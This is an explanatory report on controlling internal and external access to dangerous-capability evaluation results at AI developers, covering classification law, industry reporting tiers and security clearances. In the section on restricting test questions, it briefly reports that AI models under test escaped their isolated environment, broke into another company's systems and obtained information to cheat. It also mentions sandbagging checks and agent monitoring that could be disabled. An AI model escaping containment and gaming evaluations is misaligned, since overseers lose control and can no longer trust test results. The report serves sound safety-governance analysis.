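# Controlling who may view sensitive dangerous-capability evaluation results at AI developers

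## What an evaluation result contains and why access to it is restricted

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can give serious help with harms such as biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or cyberattacks. AI developers run many of these tests, usually before they release a model. Outside firms and government bodies run others, including the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which tests for nuclear weapons risks. Companies have tied decisions to the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger protections.

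Carter Musheno argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, that a dangerous-capability test should measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a specified harm. A high score on a hard biology exam is not enough to show this. The same model may matter little to someone without a laboratory and a good deal to a well-equipped team, so interpreting a score requires an account of the actor, the task and the obstacles that remain. The term "evaluation result" here therefore covers everything a test produces, including the questions and the reasoning as well as the score.

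### An invented biology evaluation

In this invented example, a company called Northmere is about to release a model called N4. The figures are also invented, but the design borrows from tests that real developers have described.

An evaluation begins with a threat model, a written account of who might do harm, by what route, and where the route is difficult. Northmere's staff imagine a person with an undergraduate biology degree who wants to obtain and grow a known pathogen. They divide the route into stages and ask virologists which ones most people would fail. They also set a threshold in advance. If N4 helps such a person complete most of the difficult stages, the company will treat the model as dangerous and add filters.

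The commercial version of N4 refuses most questions of this sort, which hides what the model knows. The team therefore tests a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals, to find out the most that N4 can do. Real developers have the same problem. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the report a developer publishes with a new model), Anthropic explains that refusals lowered several biology scores and that it took those scores from an earlier helpful-only version, which still refused occasionally. A helpful-only model also needs guarding, because anyone with access can ask it the same questions.

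N4 then scores 0.58 out of 1 on a long planning task. The staff suspect they have used it badly, so they give it a search tool, more time and better instructions, and the score rises to 0.81. Evaluators call this "elicitation."

Northmere next runs an uplift trial to measure how much N4 helps people. It recruits twenty participants with basic training and randomly assigns ten to use the internet alone and ten to use the internet and the helpful-only N4. Each has two days to write a plan, and outside specialists grade the plans without knowing who had the model. The average score is 31 out of 100 without N4 and 52 with it. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the 21-point difference is roughly 7 to 35 points. N4 helps, but the trial is too small to show whether it helps a little or a lot. Real trials have been about this small.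 Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one at Anthropic with groups of eight to ten people, up to two days of work, and graders from the consultancy Deloitte.

Finally, the head of the safety team writes a memo recommending that the executives treat the threshold as crossed, because the evidence does not rule it out, and release N4 with filters.

### The six things it leaves behind

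Northmere now holds a headline score, scores by task, transcripts, the elicitation method, the threat model and the memo. Some of these could cause much more harm than others if misused.

The headline result consists of the scores, 52 against 31, and the verdict. An attacker learns little more from it than which product might be worth the effort of getting past its filters. A competitor learns roughly how its own model compares. A safety researcher can add a point to a trend line but cannot tell how hard the test was. Developers readily publish this layer. Anthropic (2026) states on its Transparency Hub that it treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as able to help someone with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and that the model scored close to a stronger Anthropic model on three automated tests; the full figures are in the system card. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)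 gives a one-word verdict on biological weapons, "Limited", and a chart of uplift scores by participant.

Scores by task show where a model is strong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks, where the company regards anything above 0.80 as notable, and 0.59 on a set of virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221. On a test of evading the checks that DNA-synthesis firms run on orders, the model produced workable designs for 7 of 10 pathogens, but it needed all 10 to reach the lower of Anthropic's two concern levels. An attacker could use these scores to work out which parts of a job to give the model and which to do by other means. A rival can see which kinds of training have worked. A researcher probably gains the most, because the scores show which tests are no longer informative. Once models score more than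 twice the expert average, a further rise is weak evidence of greater danger.

Transcripts are much more useful to an attacker than scores are. A transcript of a helpful-only model working on a weapons problem gives the reader the same help the model gave, and an expert's comments may make it more useful by marking the mistakes. Anthropic reports that reviewers of Mythos 5.1 caught errors of scale and guessed figures for yield and dose. Competitors could also train their own models on long transcripts. But safety researchers need transcripts to tell whether a model with a low score could not do the task or did not try. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a check in which another model graded a random sample of 1,000 evaluation transcripts for refusals and deliberate inaccuracy. Legislators also want this material. In 2026 the office of US Rep.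 Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about security incidents in its test runs, including what prompts the models received and what their reasoning traces showed.

The elicitation method records how Northmere raised the score from 0.58 to 0.81. Much of it would work on other companies' models, including those that anyone can download, so it is valuable even to an attacker who has no access to N4. It also gives competitors engineering know-how. Researchers need it to judge whether a score is near the highest the model can reach. For example, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used light elicitation and found frontier models already close to one of the thresholds, but left open whether more effort would take them past it.

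The public version of a threat model is often a sentence or two, but the internal version may name the routes that specialists consider most promising and the step at which each one usually fails. An attacker could use that information without any AI. Competitors who saw it would save months of consultation, which would arguably benefit everyone because their own tests would improve. Researchers could check whether the tests target the right obstacle. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's safety framework, separates public biology tests from private ones that correspond directly to harmful agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them.

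The memo contains more judgement and less science than the other items. An attacker would read it to learn which protections the company relies on and what doubts it has about them, and a competitor would read it for release plans. A researcher would read it because it is the only item that explains the decision. The Opus 5 system card shows how far judgement can differ from scores. Opus 5 roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, but Anthropic ranked it below Mythos 5 for novel weapons, so a reader with only the score table would have drawn a different conclusion. Anthropic based the ranking partly on a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17, unranked, and the other delivered none.

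### Four reasons to restrict access

The plainest reason to restrict access is that evaluation results could directly help an attacker. An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads to people who could use it to do harm, and detailed weapons transcripts are a clear case. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated most of them largely feasible. Anthropic's account of those sessions includes the ratings and the scoring scale but leaves out the scenarios. Hostile readers are a real concern, since Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

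This argument has limits, which seem to depend on a transcript's score. The scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for insight that few experts in the world could supply. The safety case for restricting access is weak for a transcript that scored 0 and strong for one that scored 3, which means it contains operationally specific guidance.

A result can also expose an unfixed weakness. One security commentator, in the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company's monitoring of its AI agents did not cover all use and that there were simple ways to disable it. Anthropic described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and out of training data, from which a later model might learn them. The commentator thought this reasonable but still counted it as a loss of transparency.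 If a weakness is kept secret because it is unfixed, the secrecy should end once the company fixes it. Anthropic did eventually publish a lapse that had ended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the lapse, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and which the company made public in August 2026.

Test questions are restricted for a different reason. If they reach the internet, they may end up in training data, and a later model will then score well from memory. Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and tests, wrote a 600-question chemistry test with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026). In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy explains that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that the partners held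 the data back so that they could trust the results. Models can also cheat during a test. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's preliminary account as related by CSIS, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat. However, outsiders cannot check whether withheld questions are any good.

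Evaluation results are also commercially and market sensitive, in part because they cover unannounced models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic revealed a model more capable than Mythos 5 through its August 2026 risk report. Until then, anyone who could open the underlying results knew something that rivals and investors did not. A result showing that a model was far stronger, or far harder to secure, than the market expected could plausibly affect a company's value. That market effect is an inference, and the Model 2 case is evidence only of commercial sensitivity.

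This last reason deserves the most suspicion, since it protects the company and could also be used to hide an embarrassing finding. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) claims a narrower version of it, saying that the company removed text that would increase misuse, and commercially sensitive text where no public benefit justified disclosure. Readers cannot easily check such a claim. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complained that Google and, less often, Anthropic say they ran a test and learned from it but withhold the results.

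### What leaves a company, and who inside it may look

Three kinds of protected information overlap in this field. Classified information is what a government has marked as secret under law, with penalties for unauthorised disclosure. A company cannot classify its own test results. Sensitive information is unclassified, but its holder restricts it because disclosure could cause harm. Company-confidential information is whatever a firm protects for its own reasons, mostly through contracts and trade-secret law. A Northmere transcript could easily be both sensitive and company-confidential. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts such material into tiers. A security clearance is a government's decision, after investigation, that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a stated level. Need-to-know is the rule that even a trusted person sees only the information their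 task requires.

Most public rules about evaluation results cover what a company discloses, and few documents say who inside the company may see the results. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess their thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for catastrophic risks, lists four grounds for redacting published material (law, intellectual property, public safety and privacy). It also commits the company to disclosing that each redaction exists and sets out how outside reviewers will judge whether the redactions are fair. For example, in the contents list of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), one appendix has no title, only a note that the company has redacted it.

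The same policy covers readers inside the company only briefly. Anthropic promises to share final, unredacted risk reports with "at least 200" employees and minimally redacted ones with all "regular-clearance" staff. Few published policies give any such number. But the section containing this promise does not define regular clearance. The promise also concerns finished reports, which correspond to Northmere's memo, so it does not settle who may open the transcripts or the test questions.

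Access within Anthropic may also have narrowed. For the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic made all the redacted text available to its technical employees broadly, whereas the 2026 policy guarantees the full text only to a minimum number of people, though the actual readership could be much larger. Under the policy, outside reviewers receive a text with only legally necessary redactions, while the version for ordinary employees may also omit material for reasons of public safety or intellectual property. A reviewer under contract may therefore read more of a risk report than most Anthropic employees.

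## Sorting results by sensitivity

Deciding who may open a document first requires judging how much harm a leak would do. The US government has a formal system for judging this, and AI companies have the beginnings of an informal one. Some evaluation results have very different sensitivity levels under the two systems.

### How the US government classifies information

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three classification levels according to the damage to national security that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. At every level, the classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The order defines damage as harm to national defence or foreign relations but leaves "serious" and "exceptionally grave" to the official's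 judgement.

Only the president, the vice president, agency heads, officials designated by the president and others with written delegated authority may make a first decision of this kind. They must train every year, and those who miss the training normally lose the authority until they complete it. Everyone else who marks documents applies existing decisions from a source document or a written guide. For example, an engineer who summarises a Secret threat model in a new report marks the summary Secret because the source is.

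The subject also has to fit one of eight categories. Three suit dangerous-capability evaluations fairly well: scientific matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. Classification also has an end date. If the official cannot name an earlier date, the default is ten years. The usual maximum is 25 years, though key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction may stay secret for longer.

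An agency may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if the collection reveals an additional association that meets the tests for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. Suppose an agency gathered task scores for ten AI models and matched each score to a stage of one weapons route. No single score would be classified, but the table could show which model to use at each stage. A large collection of scores that revealed no such association would stay unclassified.

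Controlled unclassified information ranks below the three levels. President Obama created the category by a separate order in 2010 to replace agencies' inconsistent labels, such as "For Official Use Only". It covers unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect, such as a firm's trade secrets in an agency's files. A reader needs a lawful government purpose but no security clearance. This is probably the right label for much of the evaluation material that companies give to CAISI. The company's own copy is not covered, because the category includes only information that an agency creates or holds, or that someone else creates or holds on its behalf.

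### Why a company's own result usually stays unclassified

Under the Obama administration's order, an official may classify only information that the US government owns, produces, commissions or controls. Northmere, the invented company, paid for its biology trial itself, ran it on its own computers and kept the transcripts. Even if an official agreed that one of those transcripts would help a weapons programme, the order would give them no power to classify it.

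If a government agency hires Northmere to run the same trial, however, the agency has commissioned the result and may classify it. Contractors, licensees and grantees who produce something they believe needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. It is less clear whether results from voluntary testing can be classified, because the company supplies the model and the agency supplies the questions. The order does not define "control", so the answer would depend largely on the agreement between them.

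Two identical transcripts can therefore have different legal status because different people paid for them. The order applies to the government's own secrets, and danger is only one of its conditions for classification.

### The exception for nuclear weapons

Nuclear-weapons information has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which the order does not change. The Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (broadly, plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data. In *‘Born Classified’*, the media lawyer James Goodale (1979) noted that the government's legal theory was unusual because it did not require proof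 that anyone had classified or leaked the information. The government had to show only that the information met the definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the statute requires.

The Energy Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), apply to anyone who generates information that could be Restricted Data. New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed classified until the department's Director of Classification has ruled on it. But only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may decide that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and neither may delegate the decision. It is therefore unclear whether an AI developer whose model has just produced an apparently correct weapons design holds classified information before any official has seen it.

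Officials decide whether to classify nuclear information using the tests in *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, a chapter of the Code of Federal Regulations ("RD" is Restricted Data). They weigh, among other things, how widely the information is already known, whether it would significantly help a country or terrorist group make a nuclear weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If they have significant doubt, they cannot classify it. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed secret, while basic science, including physics and biology, is presumed open. When the Department of Energy classifies privately generated information, it must publish a notice, which may omit the details.

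The government has rarely used this power. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the government had classified SILEX, a privately developed process for enriching uranium, and that an Energy Department official could recall at least one other case, involving a laser method of separating isotopes. Its review of Alex Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy dated the most recent use to 2001 and called the policy "constitutionally questionable". The rules may also lapse. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) published a measure that would end them five years after 13 July 2026 unless the Secretary extends them, although the Act would remain in force.

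### The Progressive case

The best-known test of the Act came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, using, he maintained, only unclassified sources. An editor asked the Energy Department to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publishing the disputed parts.

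Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to the skill of recognising the relevant facts and putting them together, which is much of what a language model does when it answers a technical question. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many capable scientists. But it could still save a medium-sized country from pursuing approaches that would fail, which is much the same kind of help that an uplift trial measures.

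Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, which a later court could correct, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. He called this the "disparity of risk". Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, answered that secrecy was ineffective and kept citizens from forming their own opinions about nuclear weapons. Warren saw no plausible reason why a policy debate needed the technical details.

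The injunction failed to contain the information. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway. The magazine argued that the injunction should be lifted because "the secret is out", according to the later ruling by the U.S. District Court, W.D. Wisconsin, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). After another newspaper published a private citizen's letter disclosing the secret, the government gave up. The appeals court vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive* printed the article that November.

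No appeals court therefore decided whether Congress may forbid private people to publish nuclear information they worked out for themselves, or whether combining public facts can create Restricted Data. Warren's opinion may persuade other judges but does not bind them, although MTSU's account treats it as a continuing precedent. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* nevertheless argues that there is a "high chance" of liability when a model outputs nuclear information, even if pieced together from public sources. This seems too confident, because the section of the Act that Warren applied also requires reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. A developer that finds such an output in a closed test and reports it to the Energy Department is in a much better legal position than a magazine about to publish.

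### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

Because the law does not regulate most private biology results, the companies have had to write their own guidance. The main example is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025), which reflects discussions among the Forum's member firms, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. The brief sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers, and the tier for eight of those kinds may change with the result.

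| Tier | Usual tier, whatever the result | May change tier with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The public (11 kinds) | Research question; scientific domain; high-level methods; methods of public benchmarks; participant profile; results on public benchmarks; study limitations | Models tested; task examples; analysis methodology; key high-level findings |
| 2. Trusted networks (4 kinds) | In-depth evaluation methods | Fully specified threat models; detailed analysis and interpretation; high-level model enhancements |
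| 3. Private (3 kinds) | Training data; private datasets | Specific model vulnerabilities |

A benchmark here is a standard set of test questions. The trusted networks may include government agencies, researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and go-betweens. The private tier is for those who must guard against the risk, meaning the developer and sometimes an evaluator or a national security agency.

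Developers would normally name the models they tested. But if a test exposes an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise biological risk, naming the model becomes hazardous, and the developer should leave the name out unless the model is already public. A developer may later share a specific weakness more widely, either once it has fixed the problem or after a set period such as 12 months.

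How much to disclose also depends on the result. Some of the Forum's experts wanted more openness when a company claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the evidence should pose little hazard. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level. The reasoning is sound, but the public would then learn least about the most dangerous models. Anthropic disclosed more than an overall risk level when it published its test figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

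The experts disagreed about whether developers should publish model enhancements, the Forum's term for elicitation methods. Many were in favor, but others worried that a public description would help people misuse the models. The Forum put enhancements in the trusted tier because there wasn't enough agreement to make them public. It suggested that developers might still publish the number of hours spent or a general principle such as tool use. This seems inconsistent with the brief's own list, which reserves even "high-level" enhancements for trusted networks.

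Transcripts are not among the 18 kinds. Northmere would have to place them by analogy, most likely in the private tier. In that tier, the developer also counts as a single reader, with no guidance on which employees should have access. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not said publicly whether they apply these or any other tiers to results internally.

The Frontier Model Forum described the tiers as preliminary and called for regular review. Its *Publications* list, which runs to 31 July 2026, contains no revision. The list includes 2026 papers on advanced cyber risks and on nuclear security, but no title refers to reporting tiers for either field.

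### Three results under both systems

Suppose Northmere tests the helpful-only N4 on nuclear weapons and the model describes part of a weapon in detail, apparently correctly. The description fits the definition of Restricted Data and falls in an area that the Energy Department presumes to be classified. The department treated the disputed parts of Morland's article as Secret, so it would probably give this description a similar level. The Forum's brief covers only biology, but by analogy the description would be private information that Northmere keeps and perhaps shows to an agency. The Forum counts the developer among the proper holders, but under the law, Northmere's evaluators without clearances may be people who should never have seen the text.

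Even a bare score on a nuclear evaluation can be sensitive, because scoring a model's answers shows which ones are right. This is presumably one reason the NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

The biological result, the most hazardous document in the file, is the transcript from Northmere's uplift trial, with the virologists' corrections. Information about weapons of mass destruction can be classified, but this transcript is unclassified because the government neither commissioned the trial nor controls the document. Under the Forum's brief, the average scores could go to the public and the full threat model to trusted networks, while the transcript would stay private. The company's guidance is much stricter here than classification law, and the transcript's security rests mainly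 on Northmere's own rules and contracts.

In the hypothetical cyber result, N4 finds an unknown flaw in software that controls water plants and writes a working attack. Infrastructure vulnerabilities are also a proper subject for classification, but this result, too, belongs to Northmere. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes a classified benchmarking process that a June 2026 order requires agencies to create. A similar finding from that process would be government information, which an official could classify.

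The Forum's category of "specific model vulnerabilities" does not quite fit this case, because the flaw is in someone else's software and its maker needs the details quickly. But the rule of wider release after a fix, or after about a year, suits software well, unlike the government's ten-year default. An official may, however, set classification to end at an earlier event, such as the release of a patch.

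### The bird-flu papers and the level between public and secret

The Forum's middle tier depends on a group of trusted readers who can share something without making it public. Biologists tried to set up such a group in 2011. Warren recorded in the *Progressive* case that the Federation of American Scientists had warned that recombinant DNA might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, but that it also raised questions that badly needed public debate.

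Two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for people. The US government helped fund both. In December 2011 its biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a legitimate need would receive the full text through a controlled channel.

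Nobody managed to build the channel in time. Someone would have had to hold the full papers, decide who qualified in dozens of countries and stop those readers from passing the text on. Fouchier had also described his findings at a conference in Malta that September. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay, partly because countries with outbreaks needed to know which mutations to watch for. At the end of March the advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, supporting publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier still had to obtain a Dutch export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. Both papers were published in full by the end of June.

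This middle level probably failed because it came too late, so the case doesn't show that a middle level never works. The board proposed restrictions after the scientists had finished the research and begun to talk about it, and it had no list of readers and no agreements for them to sign. An AI company holds its results from the start and can require readers to sign a contract before they see them. The Forum announced an information-sharing agreement ten days after it published the tiers, so its members at least have a channel for sharing information.

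The brief does not explain how anyone outside the member firms becomes a "trusted" researcher. In the bird-flu dispute, some of the people with the greatest need were health officials far from the institutions that would have drawn up the list. A network of large AI companies and their usual contacts could easily leave out similar people.

### Too much secrecy

Governments tend to classify too much because officials can get into serious trouble for leaking a secret but rarely for classifying a harmless memo. Classification is also expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* puts its cost at $8.8 billion in fiscal year 2009, excluding the intelligence agencies, though that figure covers all classification, not just the unnecessary part. Secrecy also keeps information from people who could correct it or act on it, and it can hide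 mistakes.

The Obama White House's *21st Century Government* presented the 2009 order as an answer to this problem. Under the order, an official with significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified, and one with doubt about the level must choose the lower. Nobody may use classification to hide law-breaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. People with authorised access may challenge a marking without retaliation, have an impartial reviewer consider the challenge, and appeal the decision. An official who knowingly or negligently classifies something improperly faces the same range of penalties as one who leaks classified information, though the order does not show how often agencies impose them.

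The Frontier Model Forum's brief instead restricts results by default, and its tiers allow wider sharing only when there is high confidence that no hazard will follow. It also allows developers to withhold some methods and data for proprietary reasons, and it gives employees no procedure for contesting a label. The tiers would not forbid Northmere from marking N4's disappointing safety results "private" to avoid embarrassment.

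The reply is Warren's disparity of risk. A company that was too cautious can release a document next year, but it cannot recall a weapons transcript from the internet. This is a good reason to lean towards secrecy for transcripts and unfixed weaknesses, but a much weaker reason to restrict a headline score or the memo explaining a release decision, where the likely harm from disclosure is small. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If a mistaken finding does not reach a virologist who would catch the error, the company may rely on it and release a dangerous model, and publishing the finding a year later will not undo that.

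Northmere could easily copy part of the government's remedy. A newly classified document must normally show who classified it, why, and the date or event that ends the secrecy. If a restricted transcript showed the same details, an employee who thought the label was wrong would at least know whom to ask.

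## Background checks and security clearances

Labelling a transcript "private" protects it only if the people who may open it are trustworthy. The US government checks this through its security clearance process, which usually takes months and lets investigators search official records. An AI company has to rely on its own hiring process and whatever a commercial screening firm can find.

### How a company employee gets a US clearance

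The US government's rule for contractors, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020), allows a person to see classified information only if they have a clearance (a favourable decision on their eligibility), have also signed a nondisclosure agreement, and have a need-to-know.

Employees cannot apply for a security clearance themselves. Suppose a federal agency hires Northmere, the invented company, to run its biology trial and classifies the threat model as Secret. Northmere must show that its virologist needs the threat model for the contract and then submit her name. She fills in a long questionnaire about her past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. The government has used the same three forms for over 30 years. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council,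 which oversees federal vetting, describes a simpler replacement, but agencies collected only a little over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026.

Investigators check an applicant's answers against records and, for the higher clearance levels, interview her and people who know her. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts about 95% of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO.

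An official called an adjudicator decides whether to grant a clearance. The guidelines that the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2017 cover thirteen subjects, including foreign influence, finances, drugs, psychological conditions and past mishandling of protected information. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. An unpaid debt counts against an applicant, for example, but less so if she lost her job and is now repaying it. The adjudicator weighs her whole record and must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. Officials deciding whether to classify a document, by contrast, resolve doubt in favour of leaving it unclassified. If an applicant from a company faces refusal, she normally receives written reasons and can ask for a hearing.

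If the decision is favourable, the virologist signs a nondisclosure agreement that binds her even after she leaves the job. The government also enrols her in continuous vetting, a set of automated checks of public and government records. An alert, such as one about an arrest, prompts further investigation. Continuous vetting has replaced repeat investigations every few years, which DCSA stopped offering at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

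The new system produces a lot of work. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows alerts awaiting investigation rising from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. According to the trade news site ClearanceJobs, contractors complained to DCSA that an open alert can stop an employee from moving to a new programme and that nobody can tell them when the alert will be resolved.

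### Processing times and the number of people cleared

The latest figures for company employees come from a DCSA presentation to an industry advisory committee, which ClearanceJobs reported in 2026. They are averages in days over all initial cases.

| Level | Starting the case | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

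At both levels, the clearance decision takes longer than the investigation. An evaluation team that needs a specialist next month cannot easily wait six to eight months, so it would look for someone who already has a clearance.

Across the government, investigations averaged 82 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, and 57 days for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret, between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. These figures cover the investigation alone. Agencies used to report only the fastest 90% of cases, and by that method the averages would be 67 and 49 days. The council's supplement lists 60 and 40 days for the same quarter and does not explain the difference.

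Older figures are even less reliable. GAO examined seven agencies' data for one quarter of fiscal year 2024 and found that 86% of the timeliness statistics were inaccurate, mostly because the calculation method departed from official guidance. Much of what the government told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 made the process look faster than it was. Investigations have probably become quicker since then, but it is uncertain by how much.

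The US Government Accountability Office counted about 5.4 million people in the "national security population" on 1 October 2022. That total includes people eligible for sensitive posts as well as those eligible for classified information, so it overstates the number who can read classified files. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency continuously vets roughly 984,000 company employees. With so many people cleared, requiring only a clearance is a very weak limit on who can read a transcript from a weapons evaluation, and some cleared people have leaked information.

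### What the company itself needs

Northmere would also need a facility clearance. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, another part of the contractor rule, sets out the conditions. A company cannot apply for its own clearance; a government agency or cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the work must require access to classified information. The company must also be organised under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct.

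For a company to hold a facility clearance, its senior manager, its facility security officer and the person in charge of its insider-threat programme must each hold a clearance. The last two must be US citizens. The government may also require clearances for other senior managers, or agree to exclude them formally from classified work. A facility clearance does not permit the company to store classified documents, which requires separate approval of its safeguards. A developer could therefore be cleared to read a classified threat model on an agency's premises without being allowed to keep a copy at its own offices.

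After DCSA accepts a sponsor's request, the company has 20 days to submit its documents, according to the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*. These include a chart of the company's owners and their shares, a security agreement with the government, and a certificate describing foreign interests.

The foreign-interest review covers a risk that checks on individual staff would miss. The eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* describes this risk as a foreign interest having the power to direct or decide matters at a US company in ways that could expose classified information or harm classified work. DCSA looks at parent companies and private-equity backers as well as the company being cleared. If a foreign state fund owned a fifth of Northmere and could appoint a director, the company could be open to foreign influence through its board even if every evaluator were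 trustworthy.

A company with a foreign investor can still get a clearance. The government can accept measures that keep the investor away from classified work, such as a special security agreement. Under this agreement, the foreign owner can take part in business decisions, but cleared US citizens supervise security. Access to more closely held material, including Top Secret information and Restricted Data, requires further review. The company could therefore qualify for a Secret biology contract but have much more difficulty qualifying for a nuclear one.

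DCSA aims to finish facility and foreign-ownership vetting within 14 days of receiving the package in 90% of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. It also aims for an average of 45 days to put any required safeguards in place. The process could easily take longer for companies with complicated ownership.

DCSA continues to inspect companies after clearing them. GAO (2026) counted more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and 815 documented violations. Cleared companies do make mistakes, but an outside agency looks for them. This programme includes no comparable inspection of how an AI company handles its private biology transcripts.

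The contractor rule does not limit an agency's power to give a particular individual access to the agency's own classified information, so an agency could brief one specialist at an AI company on a threat without granting the company a facility clearance. The specialist could not share the briefing with uncleared colleagues, which would make it hard to use in designing a test.

### Q and L clearances for nuclear information

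The Energy Department has its own clearances because the Atomic Energy Act puts it in charge of Restricted Data. An L clearance covers Confidential Restricted Data and other classified information up to Secret. A Q clearance covers Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data. GAO places L in the moderate tier of the government's new investigation system, with Secret clearances, and Q in the high tier, with Top Secret clearances.

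Nuclear information requires a deeper investigation than other information with the same classification marking. If N4 described part of a nuclear weapon and the Energy Department classified the description as Secret Restricted Data, an evaluator working under that department's rules would need a Q clearance. A lower-tier investigation would be enough for a Secret document about a pathogen.

Someone who holds a Top Secret clearance has been investigated to the right depth, and the Energy Department may be able to accept that investigation without starting again. GAO reported in 2024, however, that the government lacked reliable data on how far agencies accept one another's decisions. The Defense Department also has its own label, "critical nuclear weapons design information", for Secret or Top Secret Restricted Data that reveals how a bomb or its components work. The same kind of model output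 could therefore come under different access procedures depending on which department commissioned the test.

### The UK's vetting levels

The UK has one baseline check for government staff and, above it, three main levels of national security vetting.

| Level | Main checks | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Identity, right to work, recent employment, unspent convictions | Ordinary government work |
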